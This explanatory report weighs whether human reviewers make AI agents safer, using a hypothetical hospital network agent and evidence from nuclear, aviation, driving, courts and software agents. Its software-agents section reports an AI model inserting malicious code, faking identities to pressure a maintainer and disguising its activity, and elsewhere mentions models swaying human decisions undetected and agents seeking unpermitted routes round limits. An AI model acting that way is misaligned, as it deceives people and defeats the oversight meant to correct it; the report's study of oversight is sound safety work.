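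In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Jafarli and Al-Douri combined both kinds of diagram to study the March 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. Soon after take-off, a sensor measuring the wing's angle to the airflow failed. Flight-control software called MCAS relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The researchers took five tasks from the emergency checklist. The crew had to hold the control column, disengage the autopilot, disengage the autothrottle, cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser, and adjust the stabiliser by hand. For each task, a fault tree shows how the crew could fail, and Bayesian networks connect those failures to causes such as noise, stress and poor training. The base probabilities and multipliers come from *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability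 Analysis* (Levine, 2025), which draws on nuclear simulator data, expert knowledge and psychological research. In one example, the probability of operating the control column incorrectly rises from 0.00029 to 0.0008 when the pilots are under high stress and paying poor attention.

The crash also shows why the tasks cannot be treated as independent. The pilots cut the power, which stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser. But they had left the autothrottle on, and at the resulting speed the air pressure was too great for them to turn the wheel by hand. An error probability for turning the wheel at normal speed would have been almost irrelevant at that point. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The faulty sensor had also corrupted the captain's display, so the same fault affected both the software and one of the pilots who had to correct it.

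Jafarli and Al-Douri estimate only the probability of human error in the accident. They take the faulty activation of MCAS as given and leave the probability of AI failure to future work, so their network cannot show whether pilots make such a system safer overall. That would require a probability of sensor failure, arrows from the sensor to both MCAS and the captain's display, and a branch for flights on which the software works correctly and the crew wrongly switches it off.

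## Testing the decision against experience in five fields

Because estimates of *a*, *m* and *w* often depend on judgement, an assessor should compare the conclusions with what happened when people supervised automation elsewhere. Nuclear power, aviation, driving, expert judgement and software offer records or experiments. Few compare the same system with and without a person, as the hospital needs to do, so the assessor should also check what each field compared.

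### Nuclear power: automatic protection first

Some reactor faults call for emergency cooling within minutes. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says safety systems should start automatically in such cases and protect the plant for about 30 minutes without human help. The 30 minutes begin when the control room display shows operators that a safety system has to act.

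Operators may still intervene during those 30 minutes, either by starting a safety system before it starts itself or by trying to restore one that has failed. But the design should prevent them from disabling or weakening a system that is responding correctly. In the hospital's event tree, this rule would let the reviewer correct wrong actions but not undo right ones, so the harmful override rate would fall close to zero.

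ONR bases the rule on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, many alarms are sounding, and they do not yet know what has happened. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, for example, emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back the flow of water, and part of the core melted.

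According to ONR, the purpose of the 30-minute figure is to make designers provide safety systems large enough to work alone, for example with enough cooling water. The figure does not come from a systematic study of how long operators need. The earlier formula for late responses shows that a generous margin reduces failures and makes it matter less which crew is on shift. If the median crew needs ten minutes to diagnose a fault and act, and crews vary as much as researchers found among Korean reactor crews, about 12 percent would be late with 15 minutes and fewer than 0.1 percent with 30. If crews varied twice as much, 28 percent would be late with 15 minutes and 5 percent with 30.

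ONR allows exceptions where the person is already engaged and the right response is obvious. For example, a safety case may claim a much faster response from a crane driver who hears an alarm, because stopping the crane is always correct. The rule also does not cover severe accidents beyond those the plant was designed for. Operators may have to act early in such accidents, but ONR tells inspectors to treat claims about these actions with considerable caution, because staff have met the conditions only in exercises. ONR adds that the available time is never the only influence on performance and may not be the main one.

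The 30-minute rule rests on the assumption that the automatic system is more reliable than the operator, so it doesn't prove that machines should act alone when time is short. Engineers can test reactor protection systems thoroughly because they do a narrow job, such as starting a pump when pressure falls below a set value. The hospital has no comparable test results for an AI agent that proposes hundreds of different commands. Software that restores a ward's connection whenever it drops would be more like a reactor protection system. The guide supports a way of dividing the work but gives no error rate, because it doesn't count failures at plants with and without the rule.

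### Aircraft: pilots who do not follow the advisory

Airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft. If a collision is likely, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that their advisories are in opposite directions. On most aircraft the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand, and the standard is based on the pilot starting it within five seconds.

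On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, advised the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. An air traffic controller, who was working alone and did not know about the advisories, had told the airliner to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller and the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Because the airliner's crew overrode TCAS, the cargo crew's correct response did not prevent the collision. International rules now state clearly that pilots must follow the advisory even when a controller instructs them otherwise.

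Many pilots still do not follow TCAS resolution advisories (RAs). *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar data from nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe to examine 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. A later article on the study, *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski), counts only 38 percent of them as followed. Pilots ignored the advisory or flew the opposite way in 58 percent of cases, and IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, puts the opposite manoeuvres alone at 34 percent.

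These figures understate how well pilots respond, because a crew that is climbing when the descend advisory comes can react exactly as the standard expects and still not be descending fast enough after eight seconds. At 12 seconds, compliance had improved markedly, although pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. Airline pilots generally did better than crews of cargo, military and business aircraft.

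Failing to follow an advisory is also not always harmful. TCAS can issue one when an aircraft is about to level off safely 1,000 feet from another, and pilots often regard such advisories as unwanted. The non-compliance rate is therefore higher than the harmful override rate. But Michalski and Drozdowski also found that aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance between them when pilots had followed the advisory than when they had not.

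SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, a 2011 study for Europe's air traffic research programme, comes closest to the comparison the hospital needs. It simulated the same TCAS software with either pilots or the autopilot responding to advisories. One in five pilots did not respond, while the autopilot started the manoeuvre after four seconds.

| Response to advisories | Collision risk as a share of the risk without TCAS |
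|---|---|
| Pilots with realistic reactions, one in five not responding | 33.2% |
| Pilots with standard reactions, one in five not responding | 32.3% |
| Autopilot on all aircraft, but one in five still not responding | 30.9% |
| Autopilot on all aircraft, all responding | 12.5% |

Automation cut the remaining risk by 20.7 percentage points, and about nine-tenths of that came from following every advisory. Manoeuvring faster and more accurately contributed little. For the hospital, this suggests that training engineers to handle proposals more precisely may matter far less than finding out why they reject good ones.

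The result depended on how good the automation was. When the autopilot waited seven seconds and one aircraft in five still did not respond, the remaining risk was 38.6 percent, higher than with ordinary pilots.

Assuming that people respond perfectly can hide their effect on a safety study's results. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) simulated 500,000 encounters in US airspace and found a remaining risk of 1.59 percent when both aircraft responded to their advisories. An assessor who quoted that figure as the performance of TCAS in service would be assuming that pilots never fail to respond. The figure is also not directly comparable with the European study's results, because the encounters differ.

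The autopilot also made the manoeuvres more uniform. The realistic pilots in SESAR's simulation ranged from sluggish to violent, climbing or descending at between 730 and 3,900 feet per minute. The autopilot moved aircraft slightly further from their assigned height on average, because it climbed or descended a little faster than TCAS required, but it produced fewer deviations of more than 550 feet. This may be better for controllers, who have to keep other traffic clear of an aircraft that is responding to an advisory.

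Uniform behaviour means that when the software is wrong, every aircraft using it will make the same mistake in the same situation. SESAR also tested a version of TCAS that issued its advisories three seconds later. This version reduced risk by about 60 percent compared with ordinary pilots and the existing version. But in one rare arrangement of aircraft, the later advisory sent the aircraft up instead of down and left 50 feet of separation, where the existing version had left 1,200.

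Airbus already builds aircraft whose autopilot can fly the advisory. It describes the function as help for the crew, who can disconnect the autopilot, so pilots move from in the loop to on the loop. People can also weaken automation in less visible ways. In two weeks of data, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 696 of about 122,000 airline flights spent at least five minutes in a mode that gives no resolution advisories. They attribute most of these cases to crews choosing the wrong setting.

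### Driving: two different comparisons

Waymo operates taxis with nobody at the wheel. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

This is strong evidence that Waymo's system drives more safely than ordinary people, but it doesn't show whether human supervision would make the system safer, because the analysis compares an AI driving alone with people driving alone. The equivalent for the hospital would be to compare the agent with engineers who maintain the network by hand. Even if the agent did much better than the engineers, that result wouldn't show whether a reviewer would improve its work or get in the way.

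The same fleet shows how software failures cluster. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. According to Fortune, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, but for many unrelated reasons, and no regulator bars all of them from the freeway. Despite the fleet's low average crash rate, passengers lost all driverless freeway rides on the same day. Someone at the wheel of each car could probably have recognised the closure, so people might have narrowed the range of outcomes here.

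Waymo's early tests provide an estimate of how much human supervision reduces collisions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all with a trained operator ready to take over. Whenever an operator did so, Waymo simulated what the car would have done alone. The cars had 18 collisions or minor contacts, and the simulations predicted another 29 if the operators had not intervened. On these figures, supervision reduced contacts from 47 to 18, or by about 62 percent.

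The 38 percent figure is not the operators' miss rate, because nobody in the Waymo car could have prevented some of the 47 events, such as a collision from behind. Nearly all of them involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user. The estimate also depends on whether the simulations correctly predicted how other drivers would have reacted. The operators were professionals supervising a much earlier system. If today's cars need help far less often, operators will have less practice and fewer chances to prevent collisions.

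Supervision by car owners looks weaker. In 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed while the owner watches the road. In more than half of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. These drivers had time to respond, unlike a driver who relied on the late warning in the Uber crash described earlier. However, NHTSA looked only at crashes, so its figures leave out the hazards that owners noticed and avoided, and can't show how often owners miss a hazard.

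Drivers also differ greatly in how fast they take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and nearly 800 in the longer. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found that people responded sooner when the situation was urgent and later when they were holding a device. A safety case that gave only the average takeover time would leave out how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash.

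### Expert judgement: better than the person or better than the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

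Both findings can be used to argue for human oversight, but only a comparison with the AI alone is relevant to deciding whether to remove the person. A hospital could truthfully report that its engineers make fewer mistakes when they use the agent, even if the agent would make fewer still on its own.

When people outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. Adding a person made results worse by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was the better performer. This fits the break-even condition, under which a reviewer who causes a fixed number of failures becomes harder to justify as the AI improves.

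The meta-analysis does not settle the hospital's case. Participants could usually replace the AI's answer with their own, which gave them more chances to spoil a good answer than a reviewer who can only approve or reject has. Most experiments measured average performance on tasks where mistakes were common. They were not designed to show whether a person would stop one catastrophic action in 10,000, or how much outcomes would vary between reviewers.

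Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy*, object that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reanalysed the same literature and found that people and AI performed better together in studies that told participants after each case whether they had been right. The AI's explanations tended to help when participants also received this feedback, and were associated with worse results when they did not. The studies differed in many other ways, so feedback may not have caused the whole difference. A hospital could give its engineers such feedback on planted errors, though feedback from routine approvals may make them less vigilant.

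In many US jurisdictions, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a recommendation from a risk-scoring algorithm and can override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have achieved. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

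Discretion lowered the average quality of decisions here and made them depend on which judge heard the case. But removing it from everyone would also lose the improvements that some judges made on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking recent events. Such judges are hard to identify. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it statistically, and one judge's record may contain too few overrides to tell reliably whether that judge improves on the algorithm.

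A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a result more favourable to human judgement. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that showing a judge the risk score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the score alone would have made them less accurate. The score came from a simple points system, but replacing the judge with a language model also gave worse results. The two court studies are compatible because they concern different judges and different recommendations, but they show why the hospital cannot use another institution's override rate without checking whether its AI is better or worse than its reviewers.

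### Software agents: a catch and a warning

In July 2026 a reviewer stopped an AI agent that was trying to deceive people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given several models a cybersecurity exercise with open internet access, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers who decide which changes to accept, and created fake identities to press one of them for approval. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

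A member of the public had also suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI's own oversight was slower. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute did not notice it until 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped the runs within about an hour. They could have intervened at any point, but nobody was watching the exercise as it ran.

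The maintainer was in a good position to catch the attack. The code came from strangers, it had no effect until someone accepted it, and the project would have lost little by rejecting it, even if it had been harmless. By contrast, the hospital's engineer works with an agent that is nearly always right, reads its own explanation of what it proposes, and may delay an urgent repair by refusing.

One success is weak evidence about the miss rate. A reviewer who catches only 5 percent of malicious changes would still stop a single attempt one time in twenty, so the incident cannot rule out a miss rate of 95 percent. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and rested on human vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier. If an agent tries to influence the reviewer, the miss rate may also be highest for the actions it tries hardest to get approved,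 and planted errors do not measure this dependence.

The experiment behind the 86 percent miss rate for Claude Code users shows how little such reviewers may add to an automatic check. Anthropic replaced one permission request in each of 1,053 testers' sessions with a dangerous command. The automatic classifier missed 116 of these commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those. If the testers had reviewed the commands after the classifier, with the same care, the misses would have fallen only from 116 to 110. The testers caught 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands but 5 percent of those the classifier missed, so those commands were also harder than average for people to catch.

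The classifier was also more consistent, because its performance did not decline in long sessions as people's did. But the testers were not working on their own code, and they knew that approving a command in a test environment could not damage anything they cared about. Developers with their own data at stake might pay more attention.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen between the two modes, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. Many users had already reduced their own role, with a quarter of interactive sessions starting in a mode that skips permission requests.

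Amazon has reached a similar view of frequent approvals. Lyons (2026), in *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, interviewed Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security. Brandwine described people as "not terribly consistent". He said that reviewers who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and soon a poor one. He compared them with hospital staff who run to every alarm on their first day but stop responding after enough false alarms.

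Brandwine explained Amazon's position in the interview but gave no error rates to support it. The position is also narrower than the headline suggests. Amazon wants human approval where it is absolutely necessary, and Lyons quotes Brandwine objecting to its use "at high velocity". Security guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, still recommends that a person approve code before it reaches production. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added senior engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents.

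The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* describes what Amazon does instead of requiring constant approval. Fixed rules forbid destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task. The person who deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does. None of this is foolproof, according to The Next Web. Brandwine warns that if an agent decides to upgrade a database by deleting it but lacks permission, it may look for another way to delete it. He also says humans have an advantage because they fear losing their jobs or going to prison, while agents do not.

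Anthropic sells the automatic check but also advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Both companies would let software handle routine actions and have people review only a few important ones. At the hospital, a person would review the restart of an intensive care server but not the installation of a printer driver. Neither company has published a miss rate for reviewers who see only important requests, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

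### Recovery in situations nobody modelled

The best argument for human operators comes from events that no test set covers. When the tsunami of March 2011 struck the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant in Japan, three of its four reactors lost the pumps that carried their heat to the sea. No procedure covered the damage. The staff inspected the site, found equipment that still had power, and laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable to replacement motors, changing the plan as conditions at the reactors changed. All four reactors reached a safe shutdown within four days. At the neighbouring Daiichi plant, which lost nearly all its power, three reactors melted down.

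No automatic system at Daini could have done this, because nobody had imagined the task. A human error probability from an HRA table would not have accounted for it either, because such tables estimate how often people fail at actions that an analyst has listed in advance. A comparison based only on known tasks therefore understates what people contribute, since it leaves out their ability to invent new actions.

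This argument has limits. Successful improvisation is easier to remember than improvisation that made things worse, and the operators at Three Mile Island were also responding to a situation they did not understand. At Daini, staff had hours or days to act, and they could walk around the plant and try things nobody had proposed. A reviewer with 40 seconds and two buttons has none of these advantages. The hospital could let the agent handle routine work alone and still keep engineers who know the network well enough to rebuild it by hand.

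A small number of unforeseen situations can justify having a reviewer. Suppose the agent is wrong once in 10,000 ordinary proposals, but one proposal in 1,000 arises in a situation that nobody modelled, where the agent is wrong half the time. Its overall error rate is then about 6 in 10,000, and 5 of those 6 errors come from the unforeseen situations. A reviewer who caught 80 percent of those 5 and none of the others would prevent 4 failures in every 10,000 proposals.

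That reviewer would make the hospital safer only if their interference with good proposals caused fewer than 4 failures in 10,000. At the harmful override rate of 1 in 1,000 used earlier, the reviewer would cause 10 and do more harm than good. The argument from unforeseen events therefore works best when the reviewer has little power to spoil routine work. The nuclear rule limits that power by letting operators rescue a failing safety system but not switch off a working one.

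### When people narrowed or widened outcomes

Across the five fields, people did better when they had time to understand the situation. The maintainer could leave the malicious code waiting, and the staff at Daini had days. Pilots have only seconds, and a simulated autopilot that reacted in four seconds and always followed the advisory left far less risk. But many Autopilot owners had five seconds and did not use them, so a hospital that gives its engineers two minutes per proposal instead of 40 seconds should check that they spend the extra time investigating.

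Independent information explains many of the differences that time does not. The better judges seem to have used facts that the algorithm lacked. At Überlingen, by contrast, TCAS had more current information than the controller, who did not know what it had advised. Before relying on the engineer's review, the hospital should be able to name a fact that the engineer will have and the agent will not. The operating schedule is one such fact, if the engineer looks at it.

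How often an AI makes errors affects both how many failures a person can prevent and how alert that person stays. Waymo's test operators supervised an early system that gave them reasons to intervene, while Claude Code users face long runs of harmless requests and miss nearly all the dangerous ones. The hospital's reviewer is therefore most useful in the first months, when the agent is least reliable, and a good record from that period is weak evidence that the review will still be useful after the agent has improved.

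How much harm a person can do by overriding determines whether the remaining benefit is worth having. A maintainer who refuses a good change delays the project, but a pilot who flies against a correct advisory can cause a collision. If a wrong refusal does little harm, the hospital can tolerate a reviewer with a fairly high miss rate. If it does serious harm, as with urgent repairs, the agent could act first and an engineer could review the action immediately afterwards, or a second engineer could confirm any refusal.

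The same conditions also affect how much outcomes vary. When the automation was usually right, overrides added differences between pilots and between judges that it would not have produced alone. When the automation was wrong, it tended to be wrong everywhere at once, as on the California freeways, and people with their own view of the road could have kept the errors from all happening together. A reviewer is therefore most likely to make the hospital's results more predictable when guarding against a fault that every copy of the agent shares, and less predictable when second-guessing routine work that the agent does well.

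## Writing, reviewing and monitoring the claim about the human

Safety cases often describe a human safeguard with a sentence such as "an engineer reviews every action". That sentence stays true if the engineer approves everything unread, so no test result could refute it. To be testable, the claim has to give the engineer's error rates and the conditions under which they hold.

### The wording of the claim

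*Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), the UK nuclear regulator ONR's guide for its inspectors (not the page of notes with the same title), lists five things that a rule relying on a person should make clear: what the person has to achieve, who does it, when, where and how. An AI safety case can use the same list and add the miss rate *m*, the harmful override rate *w*, the intervals for both rates and the dependence it assumes.

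Suppose the hospital has put the operating schedule on the reviewer's screen and run a nine-month trial with about 11,700 real proposals. It planted 50 dangerous proposals, and the engineers approved 8. The log shows that engineers cut off a ward 12 times by rejecting a safe proposal. The claim could read:

> The network engineer on shift approves or rejects every command the agent proposes for a server that wards depend on, but cannot edit the commands. The review screen shows the command, the affected wards and tonight's operating schedule. The engineer has at least two minutes to decide on each command and receives no more than 30 per shift. Under these conditions, the engineer approves 16 percent of dangerous commands (95 percent interval 7 to 29 percent). For 0.1 percent of safe commands (0.05 to 0.18 percent), the engineer's rejection cuts off a ward.

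The hospital should also address dependence in the claim by stating whether it drew the 50 planted commands at random from the agent's own mistakes in testing. This matters because a miss rate measured on invented commands can be too low.

A critic can now challenge the claim. If 45 commands arrive on a busy night, for example, the hospital is operating outside its own conditions, and the 16 percent figure no longer applies.

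### An argument tree for the hospital

Review alone can't meet the hospital's target of one failure in 31,200 actions, so the argument needs another safeguard. The tree below adds software that switches a ward to a spare server whenever its connection drops.

- **Top claim:** The agent's maintenance work leaves a ward without patient records for more than a minute no more than once in two years.
  - **Agent:** One percent of its proposals would cut off a ward, or 312 in two years. *Evidence:* tests and a trial on the live network.
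  - **Reviewer:** Review reduces the 312 failures to about 81, made up of 50 missed commands and 31 harmful rejections. *Evidence:* planted errors and the override log.
  - **Backup software:** It fails on no more than 1 in 100 occasions, which leaves about 0.8 failures. *Evidence:* switching tests.
  - **Dependence:** The backup software fails no more often after a reviewer's error than at other times. *Evidence:* an analysis of shared causes, such as a power cut.

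Without the reviewer, the same calculation gives 3.1 failures in two years, so on these estimates the hospital needs the reviewer to meet its target, and even then meets it only narrowly. If *m* and *w* are both at the unfavourable ends of their intervals, the calculation gives about 1.5 failures even with the reviewer. If the agent is wrong 5 percent of the time, it gives about 2.8. The hospital should publish these figures next to the 0.8 and either improve the backup software or admit that the evidence does not yet establish the top claim.

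The tree also shows why *w* belongs in the claim. Suppose the backup software could only undo the agent's last action. It would reverse most of the damage from missed commands, but it couldn't carry out an urgent repair that an engineer had blocked. If all 31 harmful rejections blocked urgent repairs, the harm from them would remain, and the hospital would do far better without the reviewer.

### Feasibility before probability

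ONR wants companies to show that a person can do the task before they calculate how often the person fails. Analysts break the task into steps, look for likely errors, compare the time needed with the time available, and identify conditions that make the work harder. They can do this by studying drawings at a table, walking through the real plant, or running realistic trials. ONR expects the most realistic practicable method, and asks for more realism when an action is new, complex or important.

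The hospital should therefore watch engineers on a night shift before it defends the 16 percent figure. It may find that the schedule loads slowly and that engineers approve commands before the schedule appears. The trial's average would not show this problem, which would cost little to fix.

Companies sometimes try to skip this work by assuming a high error probability, arguing that a pessimistic number needs no support. ONR rejects this, and its inspectors should still ask whether the task is feasible and whether the company could reasonably improve it, even if the plant would meet its risk target with the operator failing every time. If the hospital just assumed a miss rate of 0.9, it would not learn that its schedule loads too slowly.

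ONR also warns against curves that convert available time into a probability of failure, because at least two of them have proved invalid. The earlier formula for late responses is such a curve, so an assessor who uses it should check the result against timed drills.

### Limits on credit for people

Once a company has shown that the task is feasible, ONR expects three kinds of number. The first is an error probability for each action. The second is a conditional probability for each action that follows another person's failure. The third is a human performance limiting value, which is a floor on the combined probability of human failure.

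Suppose the hospital adds a second engineer who rechecks restarts and a duty manager who reads the log of pending commands. A dangerous restart that fools the first engineer is more likely to fool the other two. On their own, the engineers each miss 16 percent of dangerous restarts and the manager misses 20 percent, so all three would miss about 0.5 percent if their errors were independent. If the second engineer instead misses 40 percent of those the first missed, and the manager misses half of those both engineers missed, all three miss 3.2 percent.

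All three also work in the same understaffed department, and its habits may affect them in ways that no analyst has listed. If the hospital sets its limiting value at 0.05, it has to use that value, which is about ten times the first figure. ONR's guide explains that very low combined probabilities are suspect because errors nobody predicted could then dominate. It also tells inspectors not to accept a limiting value as a substitute for analysing how one error leads to another. Any limit is partly a judgement, so the hospital should explain its choice.

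A claim below 1 in 100,000, for one action or several combined, calls for special scrutiny but is not forbidden. ONR suggests that inspectors check whether the company relies on people where it could use engineered protection, whether it has examined working conditions and dependence across the whole sequence of events, and whether it has considered other ways to reduce the risk.

The process industries set stricter limits on how much risk reduction can be claimed for operators. An operator's response to an alarm typically has a failure probability of 0.1. The process-safety standard IEC 61511 allows at most a tenfold risk reduction for a protection layer that runs on a plant's ordinary control system, which covers many operator alarms. The alarm-management guide EEMUA 191 advises against claiming a failure probability below 0.01 for any operator response, however simple. The hospital's reviewer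 would not justify even a tenfold claim, because review cuts failures only from 312 to 81, a factor of about four.

In its guide, ONR also asks companies to look for over-reliance on automation, where people act less reliably because they expect an engineered system to protect them. The hospital's argument tree has this weakness, because engineers who know that the backup software will rescue a ward may read commands less carefully. If their miss rate doubled to 32 percent, the expected number of failures would rise from 0.8 to 1.3, and the hospital would miss its target. The hospital should measure *m* after engineers have become used to the backup software.

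### How reviewers attack the claim

An external reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if correct. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people spent about four person-months looking for defeaters in the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One they found was that the case assumed effective oversight without providing evidence for it.

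The reviewers then built a counter-case, an argument that the original case does not establish its conclusion. They pointed out that the safety case did not specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve it, how quickly anyone can intervene, or how to shut the model down. Google DeepMind's own tests also showed models swaying human decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without detection. If AI systems help write the monitoring and logging software that later oversees AI, the oversight is no longer independent of what it oversees.

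The reviewers also used past accidents to attack the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. This is a stronger counter-example than the erroneous trades at Knight Capital described earlier, because the reviewers defined severe financial harm as a loss above $1 billion and Knight Capital lost less than half of that.

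Neither accident shows how often oversight fails. The reviewers did not try to prove that Gemini would cause harm. Google DeepMind had already identified several of the same doubts about oversight, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. To address this, the reviewers called for evidence of how human reviewers and automated monitors perform under realistic, adversarial conditions, and evidence that the layers of oversight fail independently.

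The hospital can prepare by challenging its own claim in the same way. It can ask whether the trial included commands with a persuasive but false explanation, whether the agent maintains the server that stores the override log, and who can stop the agent if the engineer on shift is ill. Admitting that something has not been tested helps a decision-maker more than a general assurance that engineers are vigilant. The review also recommends stating how long a case remains valid and which changes would invalidate it, since a developer may be working to improve the abilities that the case assumes a model lacks.

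### A comparison based on agreement

Some safety cases compare a new arrangement with an old one because nobody knows the right answers. Lee and colleagues describe a pilot system for evaluating government tenders. Two people used to score each bid independently, and the pilot replaced one of them with GPT-4o. The claim was that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. Across 200 synthetic tenders, reviewer inconsistency averaged 3.0 percent for two people and 2.8 percent for a person and GPT-4o, both below a preset limit of 5 percent. The paper concludes that the government can safely adopt the system.

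The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Lee and colleagues do not define inconsistency. If it means the share of tenders on which the pair disagreed, the gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender. The 95 percent interval for 6 disagreements in 200 tenders would then be about 1 to 6 percent, and its upper end is above the 5 percent limit. The paper also applies the limit both to the inconsistency rate and to the difference between the two processes. A 5-point limit on the difference would allow inconsistency to rise from 3 to 8 percent.

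A bigger problem is that agreement does not measure correctness. A person who copied the AI's score every time would produce an inconsistency of zero, however bad the scores were. The person and the AI scored the tenders independently in the trial, but in the working system the remaining reviewer sees the AI's assessment and reasons, so agreement could rise just because the reviewer follows the AI.

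The pilot's designers sensibly avoided training the model on past scores, which would have inflated its agreement with people. Comparing the model with an existing process is also reasonable when no better standard exists. But the tender trial cannot show whether the remaining person is worth keeping, because it never tested the AI alone. The hospital can compare the AI with and without a person, and it knows the right answers to its planted commands.

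### When the law requires a person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Gaube and colleagues say its purpose is to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Oversight measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but for remote biometric identification, two people usually have to verify a match.

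The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital writing its safety case in December 2026 should first check whether its agent counts as high-risk and, if so, which date the current text sets for its category.

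A legal duty to keep a human reviewer does not make the reviewer reliable. Suppose the law requires the hospital to keep its engineer after it buys the better agent described earlier, which is wrong once in 10,000 proposals. The agent and engineer together then fail about ten times as often as the agent alone. The hospital should report this openly and then redesign the engineer's role.

One option is to narrow the override. The engineer could still stop the agent at any time, but blocking an urgent repair would require a second engineer to confirm within a minute. If only 1 in 50 harmful rejections got past that check, *w* would fall from 0.001 to 0.00002. Even if the engineer missed half of the agent's errors, the reviewed system would fail about 7 times in 100,000 proposals, compared with 10 for the agent alone. Lawyers would have to confirm that the engineer still has the powers that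 Article 14 requires.

More time to respond reduces failures caused by lateness. If an engineer on the loop had two minutes instead of one, late responses would fall from the 12 percent calculated earlier to less than 0.1 percent. The hospital could gain the extra minute by having the agent announce each risky action before starting it.

Independent evidence helps where the engineer and the agent make the same mistakes. The operating schedule should come directly from the surgical department's system, not from the agent's summary. This can also reduce differences between shifts, because an inexperienced engineer at night would no longer need to know which colleague to call.

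### Reasons that do not depend on failure rates

Some reasons for human oversight would remain even if the reviewer prevented no failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* identifies three human functions that better software does not remove. People decide what the system should do, are accountable for the result, and have the authority to stop the system when every internal check may be compromised. People need to decide what the system should do because software can only check an action against a stated requirement. If the hospital's rules omit the fact that an outpatient clinic becomes an emergency ward at weekends, a harmful restart may pass every automatic check.

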